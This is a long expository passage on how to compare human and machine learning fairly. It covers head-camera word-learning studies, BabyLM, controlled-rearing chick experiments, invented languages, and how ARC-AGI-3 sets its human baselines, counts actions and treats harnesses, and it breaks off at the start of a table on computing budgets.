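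Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, tested whether the result held for children other than S. Using automatic transcripts, they trained separate networks on each of the three children's data and tested them on 41 categories, using frames from the same child's videos. The networks scored about 51% for S, 49% for Y and at best 43% for A. A's parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view, which may explain the lower score. With about 3.5 times as much video from S as in the 2024 study, accuracy on the original test rose only from 56.9% to 63.2%.

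The input is the right kind because it comes from a real child's viewpoint, but it covers less than 1% of what S experienced during the two years of recording. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that the project encouraged families to record one of their two weekly hours at a fixed time, so the sample isn't random and over-represents whatever the household usually did then. On the other hand, Vong and Lake's networks went through their data up to 100 times and received speech as text already split into words, whereas children have to learn where one word ends and the next begins.

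Vong and Lake also compare their networks with chance and with each other, not with the children S, A and Y. So the studies show that a general learning method can learn some word meanings from this input, but not whether it learns more or less than a child does from the same input.

### Learning to see and learning to name

A larger collection, BabyView, now holds 2,701 hours from 51 children. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used the 2,441 mostly English hours. A child has to learn to see objects and learn their names at the same time. To separate these two problems, the researchers froze image networks that were already trained, then trained a simple model to connect words with the networks' output. Some of the image networks had learned from about 1.7 billion web images and others only from BabyView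 frames. The test used stock photos of 60 common objects, with four photos to choose from.

With the largest web-trained network, the model picked the right photo 81.6% of the time. With vision learned from BabyView, it did far worse at every amount of data and clearly beat chance only when it had a lot. The gap remained when the test pictures came from children's videos, so the similarity between stock photos and web images doesn't fully explain it.

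Quoting 81.6% as what a machine can learn from children's experience would be misleading because, although the words came from children's homes, 1.7 billion images is about eight times the number of fixations a five-year-old has made.

Frank and colleagues also had an AI model rate whether each utterance referred to something visible in its frame. It rated only 10% as doing so, though a check against human raters suggests the true figure is about 16%. When the researchers trained on only the selected pairs of utterances and frames, the best score rose to 88.8%. A child hears the other utterances too, although a speaker's gaze or pointing may show the child which ones matter.

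In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition by requiring the model to learn vision and language from the recordings alone. They trained two types of model on an earlier BabyView release of 863 hours and tested them on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using words from the training data. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where chance was 50%. The same types of model scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a roughly similar amount of captioned photos. These results don't contradict the better-than-chance scores that Frank and colleagues found with BabyView-trained vision, because Lin and colleagues used about a third as much video and a test that included rarer words and whole sentences.

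Such a failure is weak evidence that the recordings contain too little information, because a different learning method might extract more. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView to predict a video frame from an earlier frame plus 10% of the new one. To do this well, the network has to work out which parts of a scene move together. The researchers can then find an object by giving the network an input in which one small patch of the object has moved and checking which other patches it predicts will move too. The network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It also scored close to 100% on most tests of predicting what happens when hands push and lift things, while another video model trained on the same recordings did not. A version trained on only 132 hours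 from one child did about as well on most tasks.

None of these tasks involved words, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Lin and colleagues. The network also had some human help, because the researchers wrote the procedures that turn its predictions into answers. Aw and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks. They assumed people would be nearly perfect and compared their network with leading computer-vision systems.

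Even when children and models get the same number of hours of input, which side does better may depend on that number. Frank and colleagues assume 4,000 waking hours a year, which makes their recordings equivalent to about seven months of a child's life. One-year-olds have had more input than that, yet their parents report that they know few of the test words. In the second year, children's knowledge grows far more steeply than the models' does. A comparison at one year therefore favours the best model, but one at three years would probably favour the child. Part of the model's early lead comes from its web-trained vision, and part of the children's delay may be due to trouble showing what they know. Anyone who claims that one side learns more from equal input should state the amount of input.

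### A child's ration of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, does something similar with text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. As Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, the third round also limited the total number of words a model could see during training, counting repeats, to ten times those amounts, because the organizers thought it implausible that a child would hear the same input dozens or hundreds of times.

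That round received 32 models. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, some did about as well as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of tasks about understanding text, they scored below people. The best average over the language tasks was 63.0 with 100 million words and 58.3 with 10 million. The 63.0 came from a method that had won the year before, and no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat it. In a prize-winning paper from the same workshop, Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were much less sensitive than children to the unwritten rules of conversation.

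The word budget matches the amount of language a child encounters but not its content. Only 29 million of the 100 million words in the standard collection are speech to children. Most of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. Preparation for the test also differs. Models with so little training can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, so for GLUE the organizers let them train on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task. A person would usually get some instructions and perhaps a few examples. The extra training makes the models' shortfall on GLUE more striking, but it also means their scores don't come from child-sized experience alone.

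*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects to child-sized training sets. With so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its built-in tendencies, such as its architecture and starting values, which may have nothing to do with human ones. This is a serious problem for using the model as a theory of the human mind. It matters less for a claim about learning, because built-in tendencies are part of the learner, but a result from one architecture then can't be assumed to hold for machines in general.

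The other objection is that the approach confuses what children hear with how adults process language. It applies directly to human baselines, because a model compared with adults should be trained on as many words as an adult has encountered, which may be several hundred million.

Until recently, the standard training sets were all in English. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announce a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, which should help show how much the findings depend on English.

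### Changing the make-up of the data

The variety of people's experience, rather than the amount, may explain why they cope well with unfamiliar sights. The cleanest test is to change one property of the training data while keeping the amount of data and the network the same.

Lin and colleagues randomly reassigned some of the captions in a set of captioned photos, so the pictures and words stayed the same and only the pairing changed. One of their two models scored 66.5% with every caption in place, 64.6% with half of them reassigned, 61.2% with three-quarters reassigned and 48.8%, about chance, with all of them reassigned. The model could therefore learn when most captions were mismatched, but not when all of them were. In BabyView, perhaps 10% to 16% of utterances refer to something in view, so the mismatch is worse than in the three-quarters condition. This fits the idea that mismatched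 speech is a large part of the difficulty with children's recordings, though the pictures differ as well.

For unfamiliar conditions, the closest study is *Improving out-of-distribution generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, by Madan, Li and colleagues. Datasets such as ImageNet contain a single snapshot from each of a huge number of scenes, while a baby sees a few scenes over and over, in changing light and from changing angles. Madan, Li and colleagues built a dataset that was more like the baby's experience. Training on it improved generalization to new lighting, materials and viewpoints by up to 18%. When they trained on computer-generated scenes and tested on natural images, the gain was 17%.

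The human-like dataset in this study was 1,000 times smaller. Less data is unlikely to improve generalization, so the size difference should have made the reported improvement harder to achieve. A bigger concern is that Madan and colleagues also introduced a new network designed to use the human-like features. Training the new network and a standard one on each kind of data, at equal size, and comparing the four scores would show how much the data contributed.

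Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that data diversity drives OOD generalization, along with architecture and dataset size. But the kind of diversity also matters. When Frank and colleagues compared recordings from one or a few children with the same amount from many, the number of children made little difference. Variety in lighting and viewpoint may help a network far more than variety in homes, or one home may already contain most of the variety that a test of common nouns requires.

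Experiments like these show that changing the mix of training data can make a network more or less brittle, but they can't establish how much of any human advantage comes from the mix of experiences people have had. Testing that would require giving a matched group of people a different set of experiences, which nobody can do.

### Raising a chick and a network on one object

Researchers can choose what a chick sees. In an experiment by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. For the first week, each chick saw this object rotating through a range of 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed the same object from various angles and the opposite screen showed an unfamiliar one. Chicks become attached to what they first see, so a trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar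 object. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% on the familiar view and 69% on new views, where chance is 50%.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, ran a simulated version of this experiment on neural networks. They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated camera around it and recorded 80,000 images for each of four versions of the chick's surroundings. The main network learned without labels, by giving similar codes to images less than a third of a second apart. The researchers then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. The networks did at least as well as the chicks when the classifier learned from 11 of the 12 viewing ranges and was tested on the remaining one, and about as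 well when it learned from a single range and was tested on the other 11.

Networks that had seen more images of the chamber did better, and untrained ones did worst, so the simulated experience contributed. Convolutional networks scored 7.3% higher than the main transformer after seeing the same images, so the difference must come from the learners or how the researchers trained them. Comparing people with web-trained models can't support this kind of conclusion, because their visual input differs.

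The match with the chicks is less complete, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, while a chick had seen only one of them before the tests and never got any labels. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which scored significantly above chance, a weaker result than matching the chicks. The chicks' score also depends on motivation. A chick that recognizes its object but goes to inspect the new one gets the trial wrong, so 69% may understate how well chicks can recognize objects.

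Pandey and colleagues gave chicks and networks the same surroundings but not the same number of images. They estimate that a chick takes in about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in its first week, assuming that it learns from ten images a second and sleeps half the time. A network received 80,000 different images, or 8 million if each of its 100 passes counts. So whether the network needed more data than the chick depends on whether repeats count, as it does in comparisons with children.

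A chick also hatches with a brain that evolved to see, while the network had no built-in knowledge of objects or space. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can do this task without such knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that chicks rely on it.

### Teaching both sides an invented language

Researchers can't raise people in a controlled environment, but they can teach adults something none of them has seen before. In instruction-learning experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, people translate made-up words into rows of coloured circles. Some words stand for a colour and others for an operation. If "lug" means one blue circle and "lug fep" means three, someone who learns that "zup" means one yellow circle can work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles. In Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), 25 people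 studied 14 examples, then translated 10 new instructions and got about 81% right. They still got over 70% right when the answer had to be longer than any they had studied.

As with Dekker and colleagues' coloured shapes, the researchers know exactly what people and machines have practised, but people also bring habits to the task. In another of Lake and Baroni's experiments, 29 people had to translate made-up instructions without any examples, so no answer was right or wrong. Seventeen of them used one circle for each word, kept the circles in the order of the words, and gave different words different meanings. Many mistakes in the main experiment also followed the habit of using one circle for each word, as if "fep" were another colour.

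Such habits help when the invented language follows them and hurt when it doesn't, for example when an operation reverses the order of the circles. The habits probably come at least partly from the languages people already speak. The type of task is also less new to people than to machines, because people have followed instructions all their lives.

Lake and Baroni's network was about as accurate as the people and made similar mistakes. But it had first practised on a long series of other invented languages, as a substitute for a person's lifetime of language, and its training answers included some human-like mistakes. The experiment shows that a standard type of network can learn to generalize this way, but not that it does so after the same experience as a person.

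In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) defend this kind of preparation. People bring past experience to a laboratory task, so Ma and Peters recommend training a network on realistic tasks before teaching it the laboratory task. They also allow for a third stage, in which the network is adjusted to fit human answers. A comparison of generalization should leave that stage out, or at least test on a different kind of item, because otherwise the fitting itself produces some of the resemblance. Ma and Peters add that very simple tasks can have many different solutions. A network may therefore master a small invented language by a method that would fail on a larger one, and its learning curve and response times may show this better than its final score.

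Before the teaching starts, researchers can measure people's habits by asking them to guess or, as Dekker and colleagues did, to sort the items by similarity. They can then teach one version of the rules that fits the habits and another that goes against them. If people beat the network only on the version that fits, prior habits probably explain much of their lead. This check is imperfect, because people can do better on the version that fits fewer people's habits, as they did with Dekker and colleagues' rings and spokes.

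### Equal input is not equal experience

All these designs match the learner's external input, but critics can object that experience also depends on the learner's body, goals and attention. A toddler who wants a toy picks it up, turns it over and brings it close, while a network that learns from the video receives the resulting images without any goal or action of its own. Pandey and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study, since a chick chooses where to go and what to look at, but their networks received images in a preset order.

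There is evidence that such choices affect learning. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and their parents playing together with the same 24 toys. Networks trained on the children's views recognized objects significantly better than networks trained on the parents' views. The children's views were more diverse, so they made better training data even though both sets came from the same play sessions.

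A head camera also doesn't record exactly where the child chooses to look. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the image. The video therefore shows roughly what a child faced, but often not which of two nearby toys the child was looking at. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) crops videos around the points where toddlers looked and compares these crops with ones that follow random eye movements or none. As its title indicates, the toddlers' gaze helped the networks learn.

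The objection is correct, but matching is still useful. Researchers have to decide whether to treat attention as part of the learner or part of the data, as they do with evolution. If it is part of the learner, a network should get the whole scene and work out for itself what matters, and a child's better choices count as better learning. If it is part of the data, the network should get only what the child looked at. Researchers can train the same network both ways and use the difference in scores to estimate how much the child's gaze contributes to that network's performance. Goals and bodies are harder to transfer. Researchers can give a simulated agent a body and let it choose its own views, but then its input will no longer match the child's.

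### Choosing a design

The choice depends on the claim. To find out whether people or a model do better now, nobody needs to match their pasts. Other claims need different designs:

| Claim | Design | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child-like input is enough to learn a skill | Train a model on head-camera recordings or a child-sized body of text, with no other data | Success supports the claim, but failure may only mean that the learning method was poor |
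| Varied experience makes a learner less brittle | Change the variety of the data, and keep the amount and the network the same | The result applies to that network and may not apply to people |
| A network learns as much as an animal from the same surroundings | Raise the animal in controlled surroundings and simulate them for the network, without labels | The result covers simple skills in animals, not abstract reasoning in people |
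| Adults extend a newly learned rule further than a model does | Teach both an invented language or rule system, in versions that fit people's habits and versions that don't | Both sides still bring different general abilities |

An invented language is usually the most practical way to test whether a model is more brittle than adults, and invented video games can serve the same purpose for exploring and planning. The test should include some items that closely resemble the practice and others that differ from it in a known way, such as longer instructions. The researcher can let the people and the model practice until they do equally well on the familiar items, then compare how much each one's performance drops on the unfamiliar ones. The researcher should also report how much practice each needed, because this directly measures which learned more from the same examples.

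## Testing both on invented games

Invented video games can test how people and models explore and plan when nobody tells them the rules. But a new game may still look familiar, and people make use of that. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this familiarity helps. They built a simple game with ladders to climb, enemies to avoid and a key that opens a door, then changed how it looked while keeping its layout and goal. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so nothing looked like a key or a ladder. Other versions made objects hard to tell from the background, or made objects of the same kind look different from each other.

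People took about two minutes to finish the original game and, in the worst case, more than twenty to finish an altered one, though the logical problem was the same. A program with no prior knowledge of keys loses nothing when a key is drawn as a block, so much of the extra time probably reflects knowledge that people could no longer use. Some of it may have come from the screen being harder to make out. Dubey and colleagues found that very general expectations were critical, such as expecting things that look alike to behave alike.

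### Games that need only core knowledge

ARC-AGI-3, a set of invented games from ARC Prize, removes familiar meanings but keeps general expectations about how things behave. Its designers limited the games to core knowledge, such as basic notions of objects and space. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, things in the games can move, collide, hide behind one another, fall, bounce or pursue a goal. The games contain no letters, numerals or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go".

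Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can use up to five keys and an undo key, and in some games can click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Players know which actions are available but have to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

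The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others, and they tested this with program length. Two games count as too similar if a single program that solves both is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. Suppose the shortest solution to each game has 100 lines. Together they have 200, so the games fail the test if one program of 100 lines or fewer solves both.

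This is a very lenient test. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If each game's shortest solution is 100 lines, the games fail the test only if the second adds nothing to the first. If one game needs 150 lines and the other 50, a joint program needs at least 150 lines, so it can't get down to 100 even if the small game is part of the large one. In practice, programs are seldom the shortest possible, so the test may catch somewhat more, but it will mainly catch near-duplicates. It is also a poor measure of how new a game feels to a player, since two games with very different programs may look alike on the screen.

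Keeping most of the games secret offers stronger protection. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private (ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks) and 55 are fully private. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately made them out-of-distribution relative to the public set. But this difference between the sets doesn't establish how unfamiliar the private games are to a particular person or model.

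### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and aimed to have ten people try each game. A game entered the set only if at least two of them finished every level. Otherwise, it went back to its designer or was dropped. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. The selection rule would guarantee this figure even if most people failed most games.

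The average success rate is much lower. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people tried and finished each public game:

| Public game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 |

People finished 42% of the games they tried. One game, lp85, had far more players than the rest, but weighting all 25 games equally gives a similar rate, 45%. The rate for the private games may well be lower because those games are harder.

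A minimum of two successes also lets in some games that few people can solve. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of finishing a certain game. The probability that at least two out of ten finish it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26,

so about one in four such games would get in. If 54 people tried a game of this kind, the probability would be about 98%. A game that gets in with two lucky successes out of ten also looks easier than it is, because its recorded success rate is 20%.

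The 42% may still understate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. Players received $5 per solved game on top of a fixed fee, so they could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, but others may have given up on games they could have finished with more patience.

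ARC Prize used the same minimum for its previous set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, where between 2 and 10 people attempted each task and at least two solved it (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). For the original ARC-AGI-1, two people each took the whole private test and scored 97% and 98%. "Humans can solve every task" was therefore nearly true of each of those two people on ARC-AGI-1, but for ARC-AGI-3 it describes a group's combined results.

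### Is every player a beginner?

People had one attempt at each game and couldn't replay levels they had completed, so each game was new to them, although the format was familiar after the first. Players got through about nine games on average in a 90-minute session. The average from recorded attempts is lower, about six each (2,893 attempts by 486 people), perhaps because ARC Prize didn't count a play of 30 actions or fewer as an attempt. At either rate, most players gained some practice with the format during the session.

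By the fourth or fifth game, a player may have learned to try every key first, to treat the opening level as a lesson and to expect its rules to return later. A model that starts each game afresh doesn't get this practice, and ARC Prize's standard test carries a model's notes forward only within a game. ARC Prize's statement that neither people nor models had an informational advantage seems right about what they received for any one game, but it leaves out the practice people got from earlier games.

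Models may have an advantage from before the session. A model may have learned about ARC-AGI-3 from its public games or from web pages about them, while the human players weren't told the name of the test. To find out how much practice within the session matters, researchers could vary the order of the games and compare people's results on their first game with their results on later ones. They could also let a model play nine games in a row and keep its notes between games. If people's success rose from, say, 30% on the first game to 50% on the ninth, their average across all nine would be a poor baseline for a model playing its first.

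### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions a player needs, as a stand-in for how efficiently the player learns. This follows Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each completed level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human number of actions and a is the agent's. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the score is (10/20)² = 25%. If the model needs 100, it gets (10/100)² = 1%. Squaring makes inefficiency expensive, since a model that takes twice as many actions loses three-quarters of the credit instead of half. Taken literally, the formula allows a level score of up to 1.15² ≈ 132%, but the text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%.

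The human number h is roughly the median result among players who completed the level. With four or five such players, it is the third-best result. Because h leaves out players who got stuck, a model that matches it does as well as a typical successful player and better than a typical player overall. On the last level of sp80, for example, h can come from only two people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result, but found that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match. Switching to the median and raising the cap together increased scores by about half a percentage point.

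Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that completes all five but always takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. Because the score combines how far a player gets with how few actions the player needs, readers need the results for each level to tell which of the two lowered it.

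To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect negligible because a level completed at that pace would earn only 4%. That holds for the level itself, but a stopped model also can't reach the later levels, which carry more weight and where it might have done better. People could keep going until their time ran out.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester, scored in the same way, got 48% on the public games. This fits with a completion rate of 42%, since people also get credit for the levels they complete before they get stuck. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human score, but anyone can recalculate the estimate from the published replays.

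At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize said that humans can solve 100% of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the figure for models is an efficiency score. The average human score, about 48% and perhaps less on the harder private games, would have been a better comparison. Even by that measure the gap was enormous in March, but by the summer the choice of human figure mattered a great deal.

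### What players draw on

People can still use other knowledge in a game that needs only core knowledge. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while they played the public games. The players, recruited online, learned the controls, passed a check and then tried three games each. The dataset contains 144 successful runs by 64 people, with their speech matched to their actions. The researchers compared these with 119 successful runs by models that had software to help them remember, form hypotheses and plan.

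Players drew an analogy to something outside the game in 37 of the 144 human runs (26%) and 26 of the 119 model runs (22%). One person thought an object was a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another compared a different game to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. So some of the invented games resemble existing ones closely enough for players to notice. The program-length test couldn't have ruled this out because it compares the invented games with each other.

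The difference between 26% and 22% is too small to support any conclusion. It could easily arise by chance with this many runs, and the estimates are even less certain because the same people and models contributed several runs each. Both percentages are probably too low, since people don't say everything they think and a model can use what it knows without writing it down.

Comparing speech with written records also causes problems in the rest of the study. Liu and colleagues found 15 incorrect conclusions about the rules in the human reports, 11 of which players later corrected, and 593 in the models' records, 451 of which the models later corrected. The models' records contain far more explicit statements, and a person's false belief goes unrecorded if they don't say it aloud, so these counts don't show that models were wrong forty times as often. The study also found rough, qualitative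 descriptions of the rules in 50% of human runs and 14% of model runs. This may reflect a real difference in how people and models think, but it may also be partly because one of the systems, Schema, instructs models to write a game's rules as a program, which has to be precise.

Another comparison suggests that models also bring useful expectations to the games. People correctly described a rule before it first took effect in 4% of cases, compared with 7% to 11% for the models whose figures Liu and colleagues report. Speech is again a less complete record than writing, so the true human rate is probably higher.

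Because the study includes only successful runs, it can't show whether outside knowledge helps people win. People who failed may have drawn just as many analogies and been misled by them. A version of the Dubey experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take a game that reminds people of peg solitaire, change its appearance until it no longer does, and measure how much longer people and models take.

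### From below 1% to 100%

Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which lets a model keep its earlier reasoning (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The results that ARC Prize released on December 4 include a perfect score (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

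| Results from 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July: GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September: GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December: GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December: Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December: Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so its September score didn't come from trying more things than people do. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need many more actions than people to explore a game, even when they succeeded. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

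On these games, then, people no longer have an advantage over the best models, and the models' lead over an average player is larger than the scores suggest, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. As a claim about current performance, this is well supported. It doesn't follow that Astra learns more than people do from the same experience, since nobody matched their pasts. The secret games protect against memorized solutions but not against training on many similar games, as ARC Prize suspects developers did with its earlier puzzles. (People may have played hundreds of video games too.)

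ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. For the same reason, if people had kept their lead, it would have shown only that they were better at working out small, orderly worlds, which is one kind of unfamiliar task.

### Outside help or part of the system?

The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools or a procedure during a test. In July, ARC Prize's standard harness showed the model its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but discarded its private reasoning after every move. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI argued that this made Sol work out the game again at every move, without the plans and insights behind its earlier moves.

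OpenAI then switched on two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With no change to the model itself, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. This left it about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, compared with 35 points before.

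At the launch, ARC Prize had said its official scores would not use special harnesses, because a harness can contain its designers' intelligence and the test is supposed to measure the model's. In the extreme case, a harness that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games. ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general harnesses while seeing only three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. The results were all or nothing. On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on bp35 it scored 0% both ways.

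That experiment suggests that the format in which models receive the grid can't have been why Opus failed on tr87, since the Duke harness used the same interface. It also suggests that a harness can help a lot on some games without making the model better at new games in general. It doesn't show that every harness has this defect. A harness may contain a good deal of strategy if it includes instructions on what to look for, but it contains none if it just stores the model's own thoughts.

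*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a case in between. Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The method is general, but people chose it for these games. The 99% score comes only from public games, and when a run scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again with a second model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. The human players had a single attempt, so 99% is not comparable with the human baseline even if Schema counts as part of the system.

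ARC Prize's results for Astra show how much depends on memory alone:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting matters a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the standard score partly measures how much a model writes down. Comparing the notes from the two settings would test this.

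Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. Constantin also objects to the widely circulated post-launch comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra had the adapter and Sol did not, so the two scores come from different tests. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

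This criticism of the comparison is right, but the title overstates it. With its reasoning retained, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Astra also did far better than Sol without the adapter. The 99.9% came from both a better model and a better memory, and because their effects interact, no fixed share of the score can be attributed to the harness.

Keeping the model's reasoning between moves seems fair when comparing it with people. People remember why they made their earlier moves, and nobody would regard that as outside help. Testing people in the standard harness would mean erasing their thoughts after each move and leaving them only their notes. Researchers can't do that to one person, but they could approximate it with a relay, in which a new player takes over every few moves and sees only the past moves and the notes. If such teams scored far below 48%, the standard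 harness would be a severe handicap for people too, and a model's low score in it would be little evidence about whether the model can learn.

ARC Prize reasonably replies that its standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to keep good notes. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that this is largely possible. A uniform interface also helps when comparing companies' models, because differences might otherwise come from their software. But it doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a company's model may already use tools behind the interface, where outsiders can't see them. ARC Prize expects good ideas from harnesses to move behind the interface over time, so a feature that counted as outside help could later count as part of the model while doing the same thing.

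What the software's designers knew about the test games, and whether it also helps on games they never saw, are better criteria than where the software sits. Astra's adapter does well on both, because it manages memory in a general way and the 99.9% came from semi-private games. The human-replay harness fails both. A code interpreter lets a model run programs that it writes during the game. It brings in no knowledge of the games, but it gives the model a tool that the human players lacked. When ARC Prize tested Astra with one, Astra wrote its own maze solver, so ARC Prize described the results as those of the model and its tools combined.

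Some entrants avoid the dispute by describing the whole system as the test subject. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open model that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. While playing, the system records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files, without updating its parameters on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary design and training choices. That score is informative as it stands for someone who wants to use such a system, but researchers would have to run the same model without the files to support a claim about the model's own ability.

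ARC Prize now reports the standard and adapter scores under separate labels. Researchers should let a model remember its own reasoning before they claim that it can't learn new games. If they want to claim that it learns better than people, they also have to account for any strategy its designers put into the harness.

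## Setting time limits and computing budgets

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which works because people and models choose from the same set of actions. Most tests have no actions to count, so researchers have to limit time or a proxy for it. People usually do better with more time, and many models do better with more computation, but nobody knows how much computation equals a minute of human thought.

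### Ways to measure effort

An image classifier sends a picture through its layers once to produce an answer. This single run, called a forward pass, takes the same amount of computation in most classifiers whether the picture is easy or hard. A language model makes one forward pass for each token it writes. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, later passes can use the results of earlier ones, so it can use more computation on a harder question, as a person can put in more effort.

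Elapsed (wall-clock) time is a poor measure of this effort. A faster chip gives the same answers sooner, and a company can run a thousand copies of a model at once. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) on research problems from 15 papers. The two agents with the longest typical running times, 19.5 and 13.9 hours, were among those that met the fewest grading criteria. The paper found no evidence that agents did better on the problems they spent longer on, but they may have spent longer on harder problems, which would hide any benefit from the extra time.

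The size of a model's advantage also depends on the measure. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, making them about 8.5 times as fast. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, about 26 times what one agent cost with one model ($0.94) and 10 times what it cost with another ($2.39). The cost figures cover all tasks, including any the agent got wrong.

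| Budget | Claim it suits | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
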